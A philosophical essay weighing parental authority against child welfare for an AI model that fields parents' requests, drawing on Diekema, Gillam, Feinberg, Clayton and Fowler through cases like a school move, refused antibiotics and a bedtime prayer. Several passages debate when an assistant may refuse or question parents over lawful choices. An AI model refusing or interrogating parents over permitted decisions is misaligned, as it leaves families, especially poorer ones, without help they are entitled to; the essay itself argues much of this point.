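Another critic, Daniel Weinstock, would rely largely on schools to develop children's autonomy, so that parents could share their values more freely. Brighouse and Swift think schools help a great deal, but they also think determined parents can often prevent a child from being influenced by what the school teaches. Weinstock's solution isn't available to a girl whose only schooling comes from her father.

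Brighouse and Swift don't want the state to police parents' influence on their children. They argue that officials could not reliably tell acceptable influence from unacceptable, and that families need enough privacy to be intimate, so some parents will fail in their duties unobserved. An assistant that questioned every parent about their motives would do some of the same damage as state policing. But an assistant can decline a particular request without watching the family, so their argument against state enforcement doesn't imply that it should help with every request.

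### Moving a ten-year-old to a distant school

A mother who has separated from her son's father asks an assistant to help her move the boy to a school ninety minutes away. He is ten and doesn't want to go. She wants an application letter, a travel plan and advice on how to tell him.

Suppose she wants the move because he is dyslexic, and the new school teaches dyslexic children well while his current one barely tries to. All the reasons for deferring to parents apply. She knows how he is doing, someone has to choose a school, his education is part of the life she is trying to give him, and families can reasonably differ about how much travelling a better education is worth. His reluctance is useful information, though it doesn't settle the matter. He may dread the journey, or losing the friends he plays football with. The assistant could suggest a trial day and point out that three hours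 of travelling is a lot for a ten-year-old. If she still wants the letter, the assistant should write it, even if it would have chosen a nearer school.

If the parent speaks for the child, it is unclear who speaks when two parents disagree, as the boy's mother and father might. *Parham* and *Troxel* are not much help here because they protect parents against officials and grandparents, not against each other. In a footnote to his dissent in *Troxel*, Stevens quotes a Washington law for separating parents. Under that law, a child's best interest ordinarily lies in keeping the existing pattern of contact with each parent, except where the separation requires a change or the child needs protection from harm. The assistant should therefore tell the mother that she may need the father's agreement or a court's, and offer to help her write to him.

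Now suppose she says her real reason for choosing the school is that the boy's father won't be able to collect him on Wednesdays any more, and she asks for a timetable of clubs that will fill the weekends as well. The application letter might be word for word the same, but she is no longer speaking for her son. She is using her power over him to hurt someone else, and respect for different ways of raising children doesn't extend to that. The assistant should refuse to draw up the timetable and tell her why.

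She could object that the school is just as good whatever her reasons for choosing it. She would be right, so a bad motive shouldn't automatically end the conversation. But the assistant had been relying on her judgment that the school was worth the journey, and it now has no reason to think she made that judgment. It could ask whether she would send the boy there if his father lived next door. If she would, and can say what the boy would gain, the assistant can help with the application without helping to change the weekend arrangements.

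A parent who expects a refusal may mention only the dyslexia, and the assistant will often have no way to know that anything was left out. Even a completely honest mother might wrongly believe that her son would be better off never seeing his father again. Her request would pass a test of motives because she means to do what is good for him.

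## The view that help stops only at serious harm

To protect a child from a parent's honest mistake, an assistant has to consider how the decision would affect the child. Doctors have to do the same when parents refuse a treatment, and many writers on medical ethics recommend the harm threshold, under which parents may make even a second-best decision if it carries no significant risk of serious harm. An assistant that followed this rule would help with choices it thought poor unless it thought they were dangerous.

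### From best interests to a threshold

*Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) gave the argument its best-known form. Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician, wanted to know when the state may treat a child over the parents' objections. The usual answer was when their decision goes against the child's best interests. Diekema thinks that neither doctors nor courts really apply this rule, because society rarely requires parents to do what is best. They don't have to pay for university or find the best primary school. He gives the example of taking his own children in the car to get a coffee and pick up a video, which exposes them to a small risk for his convenience.

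Parents may also have several children whose interests conflict. Parents who refuse a treatment because they fear for their child's salvation can say that they, too, are acting in the child's best interests. Diekema thinks doctors should ask whether the parents' decision significantly raises the likelihood of serious harm compared with the other options, and should tolerate the decision if it doesn't.

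He bases this on Mill's harm principle, which is awkward because Mill denied that power over a child is a form of liberty. Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, make this objection and a more important one. Suppose parents and doctors prefer different treatments, and neither treatment would do serious harm. The threshold alone doesn't favour the parents, since one could combine it with a presumption in favour of doctors. So anyone who uses the threshold to defend parents' choices also needs a reason to defer to parents, such as their knowledge of the child or their interest in raising it.

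Lainie Ross, another American bioethicist, proposes a model called constrained parental autonomy. As Diekema describes it, parents may put the good of the family ahead of one child's best interests as long as they meet every child's basic needs. They may not abuse, neglect or exploit a child, and they must provide the goods, skills, liberties and opportunities that the child needs to become an adult who can make and carry out plans. Under this model, parents could move for the father's job even if their daughter had to leave a good school, but they couldn't keep her out of school altogether to look after the baby.

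Ross's list covers much more than medicine, which makes it useful for an assistant that also gets requests about homework and chores. But it doesn't fit well for a child with a severe intellectual disability, who may never make plans of that kind and to whom parents still owe a great deal.

Lynn Gillam, a clinical ethicist at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, arrived at a similar position by advising on disputed cases. In an interview for the Pediatric Ethics Podcast's *Zone of Parental Discretion*, she recalled that meetings often kept returning to the same arguments when they began with the child's best interests. In a typical case, a child was on a ventilator with severe brain damage and probably no awareness, and the doctors wanted to stop treatment but the parents didn't. It was hard to be sure that dying was best for the child, but much easier to agree that nothing indicated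 the child was suffering.

Gillam calls the space between the best decision and a harmful one the *zone of parental discretion*. Doctors who use her approach must also consider the effects of opposing the parents. Stewart (2018) sets out its guiding questions, which include how overriding the parents would affect the child and whether that would be worse for the child than the parents' decision.

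The political philosopher Liam Shields proposes a rival test, on which an upbringing is good enough when its shortfall from the best alternative available to the child matters no more than what the parents have at stake. One could extend the test to single decisions. Suppose a father skips his daughter's hearing test because he hates parking at the clinic, and she will likely miss some of what her teacher says for a few months as a result. A threshold of serious harm would probably allow his decision. Shields's test wouldn't, because her hearing the teacher matters much more than his dislike of parking there.

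This seems the better verdict on the father. But Shields's test requires a broader judgment than the threshold does. Whoever applies it has to know what the best alternative is and how much the parents' interest matters, and people with different conceptions of the good disagree about both.

### Two refusals of antibiotics

Diekema lists eight conditions that a case must meet before the state considers overriding parents. Suppose two families each refuse antibiotics that a doctor has prescribed for their three-year-old. One child has a mild ear infection, and the other has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

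| Diekema's condition | Mild ear infection | Bacterial meningitis |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm | No. Most mild infections clear up without antibiotics, and serious complications are rare | Yes. Without treatment, the child will probably die |
| The harm is imminent | No. The parents can wait a few days and go back to the doctor | Yes. The child may die within hours |
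| The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm | Usually not | Yes |
| The treatment has proven efficacy | Only partly. It tends to shorten a mild infection slightly | Yes. It saves most children who get it early |
| The treatment is not itself seriously risky, and its balance of benefits over burdens is much better than that of the parents' choice | No. It is fairly safe, but diarrhoea or a rash may outweigh the small benefit | Yes. The side effects are minor compared with death |
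| No less intrusive option would prevent the harm | No. Pain relief and watching the child will normally do | Yes. Nothing the parents could do at home would work |
| The state could intervene in all similar cases | No. It would have to overrule a great many ordinary families | Yes, whatever the parents' reasons |
| Most parents would agree that intervening was reasonable | No | Yes |

An assistant using the threshold would help the first parents write to their doctor and explain how to ease the child's pain and which symptoms mean they should go back. It would tell the second parents to call an ambulance and would not help them look after their child at home.

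These are easy cases, and the conditions matter more when they conflict. Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware, had an aggressive cancer called Burkitt's lymphoma. His parents were Christian Scientists and refused chemotherapy. He would die without it, so their refusal clearly put him at risk of serious harm. But the treatment was itself toxic and life-threatening and gave him less than a 40% chance of survival, so the Delaware Supreme Court let the refusal stand. In Diekema's scheme, the case for intervening failed on the balance of benefits and burdens. He accepts that people could disagree with the court about that balance, but he thinks the court was right to consider the harm to Colin and not his parents' religion.

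Diekema excludes the parents' reasons because he thinks only the likely outcome for the child matters. Under the threshold, an assistant would help a mother move her son to a distant school even if she wanted to spite his father, unless losing contact with his father put the boy at significant risk of serious harm.

Not everyone accepts the exclusion of parents' reasons. Bioethics Today's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* discusses an article by Moore and Caruso Brown, who argue that these reasons are ethically significant and not merely useful to know. They are at least useful to an assistant. For example, a father who refuses antibiotics because he thinks his daughter is allergic to penicillin may only need to hear that there are other antibiotics.

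### Vagueness, small harms and the best-interests reply

Critics say that "serious harm" is no clearer than "best interests". Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need*, tests this on English law, which already uses a harm threshold for removing children from their parents. He compares four cases of childless couples who had fertility treatment at clinics in Africa and came home with babies who were not genetically theirs. In each case the woman believed she had given birth to the child, and the couple's care seemed exemplary. In one case, the judge found a risk of harm because the boy would grow up believing his birth was a miracle, might be devastated to learn the truth, and would have no family medical history. The court removed him permanently. In two of the later cases, according to press reports, the couples kept the children.

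The cases are good evidence that judges can disagree about harm, and perhaps not only about how serious it is. In one of the later cases, the judge thought the child had been harmed, but not by the couple.

Diekema accepts that applying the threshold will always involve interpretation. His main objection to the best-interests standard is that it answers the wrong question, so even a vague answer to the right one is an improvement. Wilkinson (2019), in *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making*, similarly replies that the threshold is no vaguer than the best-interests standard and that the other arguments for it don't depend on its being precise. This defence is fair, but it concedes that an assistant can't simply look up where to stop. The threshold gives clear answers about ear infections and meningitis but much less clear ones about a child's false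 beliefs.

Birchley also thinks judges avoid the word "harm" when they sympathise with the parents, because it sounds like an accusation of bad parenting. An assistant has the same reason to explain a danger without accusing anyone.

Another objection is that the threshold tolerates small harms that add up. A mother might ask an assistant for a note excusing her nine-year-old from school because he slept badly. One missed day hardly matters, but if she asks for sixty such notes in a year, he may fall badly behind.

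Victoria's Child Protection Manual quotes a statute under which harm can "accumulate through a series of acts, omissions or circumstances". New Zealand's official guidance, Oranga Tamariki's *Cumulative harm*, advises that minor harms over time can be as damaging as a single major event. A defender of the threshold can answer this objection in the same way, by applying the threshold to the whole pattern, so that the sixty notes together would count as a serious harm even though no single note would.

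But this answer is hard to carry out. South Australian law requires people assessing a child's risk to consider the history of the child's care, yet *Cumulative Harm*, from the state's Department of Human Services, reports that responses there still focus largely on incidents. An assistant that treats every conversation as new would do worse, because each note would look like the first. Diekema's requirement that harm be imminent adds to the difficulty, because no single day off brings the harm much closer. When harm is not imminent, he advises postponing intervention and continuing to work with the parents, which seems right for the boy. The assistant could ask what is keeping him awake before it writes another note.

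Some small losses never add up to serious harm. A boy whose family always gives his sister's needs priority may have a somewhat worse childhood than he could have had, and Ross's model allows this if the boy's basic needs are secure. Defenders of the threshold have to accept such losses, but they can reply that preventing them would require someone to supervise ordinary family life.

Defenders of the best-interests standard object that it already leaves room for parents. Archard and colleagues point out that doctors often consider several treatments reasonable, and that parents' preferences then help decide between them. They add that a medically second-best treatment can serve the child's interests overall if it keeps the parents and doctors working together. Diekema replies that a standard that no longer requires what is best has become a different standard and should have a different name.

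Salter (2026) asked a conference on healthcare ethics how much the two sides really disagree, referring to a symposium that had brought together Diekema, Ross and several of their critics. Wilkinson shows that the standards lead to different conclusions when the stakes are low. A second helping of supper may be in a hungry child's interests, but going without it isn't a significant harm. Parents ask assistants about everyday matters like supper far more often than about life support, so the difference could matter more for assistants than for courts.

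### Declining to help and overriding a parent

Diekema meant his conditions to apply to a state that can order a treatment and, if necessary, take custody of the child, whereas an assistant that declines to write a letter does neither.

Doctors, too, can decline a request without overriding anyone, and Wilkinson uses two cases to show the difference. Newborn babies routinely get an injection of vitamin K to prevent a rare bleeding disorder. One baby's parents accept the injection but also want extra blood tests and a second dose a few weeks later. Wilkinson thinks the paediatrician may refuse because the extras would do hardly any good, even though they would also do very little harm. In the second case, the family's GP agrees to provide them. Wilkinson thinks that if the paediatrician wanted a court to stop the GP, she should have to show that the extras were likely to cause the baby significant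 harm.

Gillam gave a harder example on the Pediatric Ethics Podcast. A child's parents wanted a surgeon to amputate a leg that might have been saved, because they thought a prosthesis would be better than repeated attempts at reconstruction. Their decision seemed to fall within the zone of parental discretion, but the surgeon would have had to remove the leg while believing it was wrong to do so. Gillam treats clinicians' right to decide what they will and won't do as a separate consideration from whether the parents' choice is harmful.

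If assistants have the same latitude, they can decline requests that risk far less than serious harm. They would not need to show that the danger was imminent or that every alternative had failed, because those conditions exist to limit the use of force.

However, some of the doctors' reasons don't apply to assistants. Wilkinson worries that unnecessary treatment uses up money and intensive-care beds that other children need, whereas a letter costs almost nothing. The surgeon would cut off the leg himself, while an assistant that drafts a letter is usually several steps away from any injury. It is also uncertain whether an assistant has a conscience to respect. The reason that best applies to assistants is that an adviser need not put its skill into a plan it thinks is bad for a child.

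There is also an argument for holding assistants to a stricter standard than individual doctors. The parents Wilkinson discusses could go to their GP, and his compromise protects parents' access to a treatment only when other qualified professionals are willing to provide it. A second opinion is worth having because doctors differ. Copies of the same AI model will tend to respond similarly, and a competitor's assistant may have a similar policy. If assistants refuse to help, a wealthy father can pay a solicitor to write his letter, but a father who has little money and writes English badly may have no comparable help.

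*Reconsidering Inducing Immunity* (Verweij and Pierik, 2026) holds that a policy is coercive only if it restricts people's options by threatening something they are entitled to. On this account, an assistant's refusal to help a parent is coercive only if parents are entitled to its help. Nobody is entitled to have a neighbour draft their letters. But if most families came to use assistants for dealing with schools, hospitals and government offices, a parent whom the assistant refused to help would be at a real disadvantage, and a claim to help with lawful decisions would become more plausible.

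Even then, "coercion" seems too strong a word, because the parent can still decide and act. The objection is better described as one about fairness, because two parents have the same right to make a decision but only one can easily carry it out. That is a reason for an assistant to be slower to refuse than a single doctor would be, especially when the parent has nowhere else to go. It doesn't support the parents who want to keep a child with meningitis at home, since a lack of other help doesn't make their plan less dangerous.

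Suppose the father who writes English badly wants to withdraw his seven-year-old from speech therapy because the appointments cost him half a day's wages. The therapy is helping, and the assistant thinks stopping is a mistake, but the boy would not be at significant risk of serious harm. A father with better English could cancel by email in two minutes. The assistant should say what the boy may lose and offer to ask the clinic for a later appointment, but if the father still wants to stop, it should write the letter withdrawing his son.

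An assistant has more freedom to refuse when it would be doing the harm itself. A father might ask for a message to send his ten-year-old daughter every morning, mocking her weight so that she will eat less. No court would intervene over one such message. But the assistant would be writing the insult, and he has no claim to its help with that, no matter how few other people would write it for him.

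## The view that the child's future choices must be kept open

Parents can raise a healthy, well-schooled child and still make some of the biggest choices of her life for her before she turns eighteen. The harm threshold would miss much of this, because a girl trained for one sport from the age of five, or a boy raised in a faith he never chose, may have had a happy childhood. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and Matthew Clayton both tried to explain what parents owe such children without judging whether sport or faith is good for them. Feinberg thought parents should leave the child enough options to choose from later. Clayton thinks parents should not raise the child in their own religion or ideals at all.

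### Rights held in trust

Feinberg coined the phrase "the child's right to an open future" in 1980. He meant the rights that adults have because they can make their own decisions, such as the right to practise a religion. A baby cannot use these rights, but other people can violate them in advance. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old's right to walk down the pavement, which someone could violate now by cutting off the baby's legs. Feinberg called such rights *rights-in-trust*, because adults must save them for the child until the child can use them. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) adds that the trustee protects these rights partly against the child, and presumably also against parents.

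Millum reconstructs the argument from future self-determination roughly as follows. Adults have rights that protect certain choices, and nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification. A child will have these rights when she grows up. It would be wrong for her parents to choose her religion or career for her then, so it is wrong for them to do it now.

Millum thinks the last step fails, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A small child isn't yet making autonomous decisions, so there are none to respect. Millum also thinks the example of the baby's legs is misleading, because cutting them off violates a right the baby already has and destroys the capacity to walk rather than the option of taking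 a particular walk.

This objection seems right about most of what parents do, but perhaps not all. Suppose a father promises his five-year-old in marriage, and his relatives will force her to go through with it when she is twenty. He is arranging now to override a decision she will make then, and her future right to choose a husband is a good reason to condemn that. If he only moves her to a village with few young men, she has fewer choices, but he doesn't override her decision. So Feinberg's argument works well against acts that will still bind the adult, but much less well against those that only narrow her options.

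### Gymnastics from the age of five

The parents of a five-year-old who loves tumbling hope she will compete internationally, and they ask an assistant for a training plan. She would start at six hours a week and reach twenty-five by age nine, with schooling at home to fit around the gym.

The plan would close off many options, because she would have little time for other sports, a musical instrument or friends outside the gym, and some skills are very hard to acquire later. But no upbringing keeps every option open, because a child's time is limited. Elite gymnastics is itself very hard to take up later, so if her parents wait until she is old enough to decide for herself, they will in effect have decided that she won't be an elite gymnast.

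Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach maturity with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". That probably counts against the plan, since a girl who tries six activities keeps more options than a girl who does one. But it is unclear how to count options, or why five she would never want should outweigh one she would love. Millum's examples show how much the strong version would forbid. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons. Graeme refuses to have his baby daughter baptised into a sect that only admits people baptised as infants. Both parents have narrowed a child's future, but it is hard to believe that either has violated the child's rights.

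Elsewhere Feinberg refers only to "key options", and most philosophers who cite him take him to mean that parents owe a child a reasonable range. This view is much more plausible. It would allow the gymnastics if the girl could also reach eighteen with a sound body, a decent education and some idea of life outside the gym. An assistant could plan her training hours but object if her lessons at home stopped at basic arithmetic. That problem might not meet the harm threshold for years, especially if she was happy and winning medals.

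Someone still has to decide which options are key. Literacy is an easy case, but parents who admire sporting greatness may count an Olympic career as key, while others would count an ordinary adolescence. Millum concludes that the right can't settle such disputes, because we have to know what children are owed before we can work out how open their futures should be. Millum (2025) goes further in *No right to an open future*, arguing that the justified claims people base on this right actually rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. He seems largely correct, though parents of a talented five-year-old may still take the phrase as a reminder to think about the woman she will be at thirty.

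Feinberg also hoped that parents could follow the child's own inclinations, which he thought would serve both her self-determination and her fulfilment. This girl already loves tumbling. But by nine she may want to be a gymnast partly because she has spent four years in a gym, and nobody will be able to separate her natural inclination from her training. Millum adds that going against a child's inclinations can be good for them, as when a shy child practises talking to people.

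Feinberg worried about how upbringing shapes character, but he thought parents could make "every reasonable effort" to pass on their values (Franklin-Hall 2019, *What Parents May Teach their Children*). He therefore placed few limits on religious upbringing.

### Clayton's comparison of parents with the state

Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, rejects that permission. His starting point is the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and about what makes a life go well. Rawls concluded that the state should justify its use of power by *public reasons*, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept despite these disagreements. Clayton extends this requirement to the family:

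1. Citizens do not choose to live under the state, which forces them to do things and has a profound effect on their lives.
2. People under such a power can be independent, in the sense of setting their own ends, only if it follows principles they can accept whatever their religion or view of the good life.
3. Parents have the same kind of power over their children.
4. So parents should also follow principles that their children can accept, whatever views the children come to hold.

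A three-year-old has no considered views for her parents to go against, but Clayton argues that she will have them later and can then judge how her parents raised her. He thinks it is morally troubling if she rejects her upbringing, so parents have weighty reasons to avoid this. They know that she might reject a religious upbringing, because nobody can predict which religion, if any, a free adult will choose. They can also raise her adequately without religion. Clayton concludes that parents have a weighty reason not to enrol her in one.

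He calls the wider practice *comprehensive enrolment*, which means raising a child within the parents' own conception of the good. Parents do this when they baptise a child, or encourage her to pray or believe, in order to make her a Christian or a Hindu, for example. Atheists do it when they encourage a young child to reject religion, as do parents who steer a child towards their own ideals of work or sexuality.

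Clayton thinks enrolment is wrong even if the child will be perfectly able to leave. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, describes Clayton's comparison with a patient in a coma. A surgeon shouldn't give the patient a nose job, or improve the patient's fertility, without waiting to ask. The fertility case shows how Clayton differs from Feinberg, because Clayton thinks the operation would be wrong even though it would give the patient more options.

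On this view, parents should still help the child learn to think about how to live. They should also teach her to treat other people justly, even if she later wishes they hadn't. Clayton thinks they may teach her well-established science too, because citizens need it to make responsible decisions about matters like public health. That gives him a reason to include evolution in the home-schooled girl's biology course, whether or not knowing about it will make her life go better. He admits that this reason needs a fuller defence.

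### Infant baptism and parents' motives

A couple ask an assistant to help them plan their baby daughter's baptism. They are believers, and they want her to grow up in the Church.

Feinberg's right to an open future gives the assistant little reason to hesitate to help with the baptism. The baby will not remember the ceremony, and she can leave the Church or join another. Clayton would object that her parents are making her a member and taking on religious commitments in her name. This may matter little to her if she becomes an atheist, but she may mind a good deal if she joins a church that baptises only people who can profess their own faith.

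She might also become a devout Catholic and wish that her parents had baptised her. Clayton has a fairly good reply, which is that she can still ask for baptism at nineteen but can't go back and refuse one she was given as a child. But Hohl suspects that symbolic acts like baptism are best treated separately, because the ceremony does not by itself influence what the child comes to value. This seems right, and Clayton's objection has more force against the ten years of prayers and Sunday school that usually follow.

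His objection also depends on the parents' aims. Hohl quotes his example of two children who eat meat, one whose parents want her to have a balanced diet and one whose parents want to make her a carnivore. Only the second couple are enrolling their child. Similarly, parents may let a small girl dance freely even if they foresee that she could become a puritan who condemns dancing. The gymnast's parents may support her training if they are responding to her own enthusiasm and needs, but the same timetable would be objectionable if they had decided that athletic excellence is the life for her.

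Clayton's 2025 book, *Independence for Children*, keeps the central argument and extends it to work, consumption, gender and diet. He argues that parents owe children an upbringing from which they will not later be alienated, and that as children develop they become entitled to follow their own views of religion and wellbeing. His position has changed most clearly on religious schools. In 2013, he was unsure about parents who chose one only to give their child an alternative to a commercial culture, but he now argues that society should phase these schools out.

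### Objections to the comparison

Christina Cameron denies that the demand for public reasons applies to parents. *Is Clayton correct to say that parental power should be constrained*, an essay on her exchange with Clayton, describes her counterexample, a pet guinea pig. The guinea pig didn't choose its owner, who can force it to do things and greatly affects its life, but nobody thinks the owner needs reasons that the guinea pig could accept. Cameron thinks that public reasons are owed to people who are already free and equal, and that children are not. Clayton replies that a child, unlike a guinea pig, will one day be able to judge the rules it lives under.

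This answers the example, but it also shows that the comparison with the state matters less than it first appears to, because the adult's later judgment matters most. People reject many parts of their childhoods, such as piano lessons, without their parents having wronged them, so Clayton needs to show that religion is different. One reason he gives is that people find it hard to abandon a way of life their parents gave them. Cameron points out that some doctrines are easy to give up, however one came to hold them. Clayton says he would oppose enrolment even if leaving involved no hardship, so the disagreement depends on whether making a child serve ends she may later reject is wrong in itself.

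Johannes Giesinger accepts that public reason applies to political arrangements for bringing up children but thinks it can permit enrolment. As Franklin-Hall summarises the argument, children can become autonomous only if they start from a foundation of values and beliefs, and initiation into a comprehensive doctrine provides that foundation. Clayton replies that plenty of autonomous people grew up without a religion or other comprehensive outlook. His reply is convincing about religion, but it is much less obvious that anyone grows up without some outlook on what matters in life.

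Franklin-Hall argues first that neutral parenting is partly incoherent. Clayton wants parents to teach justice, but a child will soon ask why he has to be fair when he doesn't want to be. Parents might appeal to God's law, human dignity or an agreement between people, but each answer belongs to a wider view that others reject. If they answer that fairness needs no further justification, Franklin-Hall thinks they are teaching a comprehensive doctrine too.

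He probably expects too much from the conversation. A father can tell his four-year-old to share the swing because the other girl has been waiting and is upset, and stop there without implying that there is no deeper reason. This is harder with a nine-year-old who keeps asking why, but by then her father can tell her what he believes and that other people disagree.

Franklin-Hall's second argument is that the neutrality is superficial. Children pick up values whether or not anyone teaches them. He has seen preschool children in Manhattan take an interest in whose apartment is bigger, because adults talk about this when they visit one another. If parents do nothing to shape a child's values, her surroundings and temperament will shape them, and she may later reject those values just as she might have rejected her parents' religion. He also expects that a child raised in no particular faith,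 but taught to respect freedom, equality and scientific inquiry, will end up thinking like a secular liberal about most other things.

Clayton can reply that foreseeing an influence is different from intending it. This is a good defence of a state that leaves adults alone, since adults are responsible for their own values. It is less convincing for parents, who are responsible for a small child's surroundings as well as for what they tell her. If they can see that she is learning to rank people by their apartments, they can hardly excuse themselves by saying they never meant to teach her that.

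Franklin-Hall also distinguishes justifying the parental role from justifying what parents do within it. A society can defend freedom of religion with reasons everyone can accept, and a Muslim can then worship for purely Muslim reasons. Likewise, parents might have to respect publicly justified limits, such as a duty to educate their child, but be free to follow their own faith within them. Even the Amish parents who went to court over their children's schooling appealed to religious freedom, not to the superiority of Amish life. If this is right, Clayton's first three steps show that parental power needs limits everyone can accept, but not that every decision within those limits must be neutral.

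### Whether autonomy is itself a view of the good

Both theories protect a child's ability to choose how to live, but some parents think obedience to God matters far more than choosing for oneself. These parents could object that Feinberg and Clayton are simply imposing liberalism on children.

Clayton replies that anti-perfectionists never meant to exclude every ideal. They exclude religious and similar ideals because they accept the ideal that people should set their own ends. He also thinks a child needs only enough rational ability to do this, so parents don't have to raise her to be a philosopher. His position is consistent. He accepts that respecting a child's independence will sometimes make her life go less well than it could have, so he isn't covertly claiming that independent people live better.

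But a theory can be consistent without being neutral. Parents who believe that their daughter's salvation depends on an early faith are unlikely to be reassured by a theory that puts her independence first even when this makes her life worse. They may value their own freedom from the state, which gives them some reason to care about independence, but it doesn't oblige them to want a three-year-old to be equally independent of them.

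How much neutrality a theory gives up depends on what it requires of parents. Nearly all parents, whatever their outlook, can see why their daughter should learn to read and be able to refuse a marriage. Far fewer could accept that they shouldn't encourage her to share their faith. A moderate version of Feinberg's view therefore relies on a much less controversial idea of autonomy than Clayton's does.

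### What an assistant would decline

An assistant that followed the moderate version of Feinberg's view would decline fairly few requests. It would not help arrange a child's marriage or plan an education that left her unable to earn a living outside her parents' community. It would help with the baptism, and with the gymnastics if her schooling was sound.

Clayton's theory would affect far more families. Suppose a mother asks for a four-line prayer to say with her three-year-old at bedtime. On this view, if she hopes it will help her daughter grow up a Christian, she is enrolling her in the religion. If she only wants something calm and familiar, the same prayer may be acceptable. An assistant that accepted Clayton's view would have a reason to ask about her motive, and it would have to ask the same of a father who wanted a picture book about a world without gods. Most parents would resent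 the question, and many would have both motives.

Like Brighouse and Swift, Clayton does not want the law to police parents, as Franklin-Hall notes. But an assistant that declined to write a prayer would impose on all religious parents at once a theory that most of them reject. An assistant serving millions of families who disagree about religion is more like Rawls's state than a mother putting her daughter to bed is, so the demand for neutrality seems to apply more naturally to the assistant than to her. Clayton could rightly object that this is neutrality towards parents and not towards their daughters, but a bedtime prayer takes very little away from a girl who can give it up later.

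Hohl proposes a less restrictive test. Under it, parents may try to convince a child of their views but may not control what the child ends up believing. They should encourage questions, tell the truth, respect other views, let the child spend time with adults who think differently, and not punish disagreement. The test would still count against much religious upbringing, including prayers a child learns by routine before she can think about them. Hohl accepts that it belongs to a broadly liberal outlook. But several of its conditions concern things an assistant can see in the request.

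The assistant should write the prayer the mother wants for her three-year-old daughter. If she asks for a line warning that God stops loving little girls who doubt him, the assistant should leave it out and tell her why. The line would teach the girl to be afraid of changing her mind, and the assistant can object to that without deciding whether God exists or why the mother wants her daughter to pray.

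## The view that the assistant must judge the child's good

An assistant can leave out the line about little girls who doubt God without taking a position on God, but it does have to judge that this kind of fear is bad for a three-year-old. Her mother might disagree, perhaps because she grew up with the same fear and is grateful for it. On the last of the four views, an assistant can't avoid disagreements like this one, so it should work out what is best for the child and act on that.

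### The argument from harm

The case for this view is short:

1. To protect a child, an assistant has to recognise when a request would harm the child.
2. A harm is a setback to the child's interests.
3. Nobody can say what a child's interests are without an account of what is good for children.
4. So an assistant that protects children cannot be neutral between conceptions of the good.

The first two steps are hard to deny. But the conclusion follows only if some parents' conceptions of the good conflict with the account in the third step. An assistant that relied only on the claim that starvation is bad for babies would not take sides in any dispute parents actually have.

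Suppose a father asks for a summer timetable that has his nine-year-old son doing eight hours of maths a day, six days a week, for ten weeks, so that the boy can win a scholarship. The boy would eat and sleep well. The plan probably wouldn't meet a threshold of serious harm, and the boy might end the summer with more options. An assistant that judged the boy's good would still object, because this is a miserable way for most nine-year-olds to spend a summer.

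### Fowler's case for perfectionism about children

In *Perfectionism for children, anti-perfectionism for adults*, the philosopher Tim Fowler (2014) defends what he calls restricted perfectionism, the view that a state should act on a judgment about what is good for children even if it must stay neutral about how adults live. He considers four leading arguments for anti-perfectionism and concludes that none applies to children. His later work addresses three arguments, which appeal to disagreement, respect and legitimacy. A fourth familiar argument is that perfectionism is paternalistic.

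The objection that this is paternalistic is the easiest to answer. A state that made adults take music lessons for their own good would be wrongly treating them like children, but this objection doesn't apply when they are children. Gheaus (2015), in *The ‘Intrinsic Goods of Childhood’ and the Just Society*, points out that a liberal state can give adults money and let them decide whether to spend it on music. A five-year-old can't use money that way, so adults have to choose and provide particular goods, and may have to make the child accept them. This answer is weaker for a fifteen-year-old, who can make many of these choices.

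The argument from disagreement relies on Rawls's claim that free citizens will always differ about the good. Fowler (2021) replies in *The Case against Neutrality* that much of this disagreement exists because people adopt their community's beliefs, not because reason can't settle the matter. He adds that children have a powerful interest in coming to hold a well-supported conception of the good. The first point, if true, also gives the state less reason to be neutral between adults, so only the second is specific to children.

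One argument for state neutrality is that equal respect requires it, because a state that promotes one way of life slights people who have chosen another. In *The Case against Neutrality*, Fowler answers that respecting a child means giving them a good upbringing. A four-year-old hasn't chosen a way of life, so the state doesn't slight him by promoting one. His parents have chosen one and may well feel insulted, but respecting their choice for themselves doesn't obviously require letting them give him a worse life.

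Finally, the argument from legitimacy is Rawls's demand that the state justify its power by public reasons. In *Liberalism, Pluralism and Education*, Fowler (2010) used this argument against Rawls's own theory. Children are citizens too, and education policy affects them more than anyone. He argued that Rawls's theory takes no account of how different kinds of education affect children's welfare, so children could reasonably reject it. At that time he still opposed perfectionism, because it would impose one group's views on everybody else, and hoped to protect children's welfare without it.

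*Political Liberalism and the Interests of Children* (2011), a reply to Fowler, denies that neutral liberals must choose between giving up neutrality and allowing harm to children. The dilemma arises only if they give parents wide freedom over a child's education, and the reply argues that they need not. Clayton, for example, combines neutrality with strict limits on parents.

Clayton also points out that a perfectionist permits a Christian upbringing only if a Christian life really is good for the child, or if the available evidence indicates that it is. Religious parents may not expect that their sincere belief isn't enough. A thoroughly perfectionist assistant would therefore need a view about Christianity before it wrote a bedtime prayer, and very few parents would want an AI company to supply that view.

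*The Case for Restricted Perfectionism in Upbringing* (Mills, 2023) defends perfectionism in parenting and anti-perfectionism in education. It is unclear whether an assistant's help counts as parenting or education. The assistant is like a mother's pen when it writes a prayer for her, but more like a school in that a single company designs it for families of every religion.

### What a judge of best interests would need to know

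The best-interests standard is the usual legal form of this view. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires that in all actions concerning children by courts, legislatures, administrative authorities and welfare institutions, "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration". The word "a" allows for other considerations. The Convention binds states, but the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child held in *General comment No. 14* (2013) that states must also ensure that private organisations take children's interests into account when their decisions affect a child. Those organisations could easily include AI developers.

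The Committee holds that every right in the Convention is in the child's best interests and that none ranks above another. It does not try to prescribe what is best for a child in any given situation. A decision-maker therefore has a long list of things to consider but no way to rank them when they conflict.

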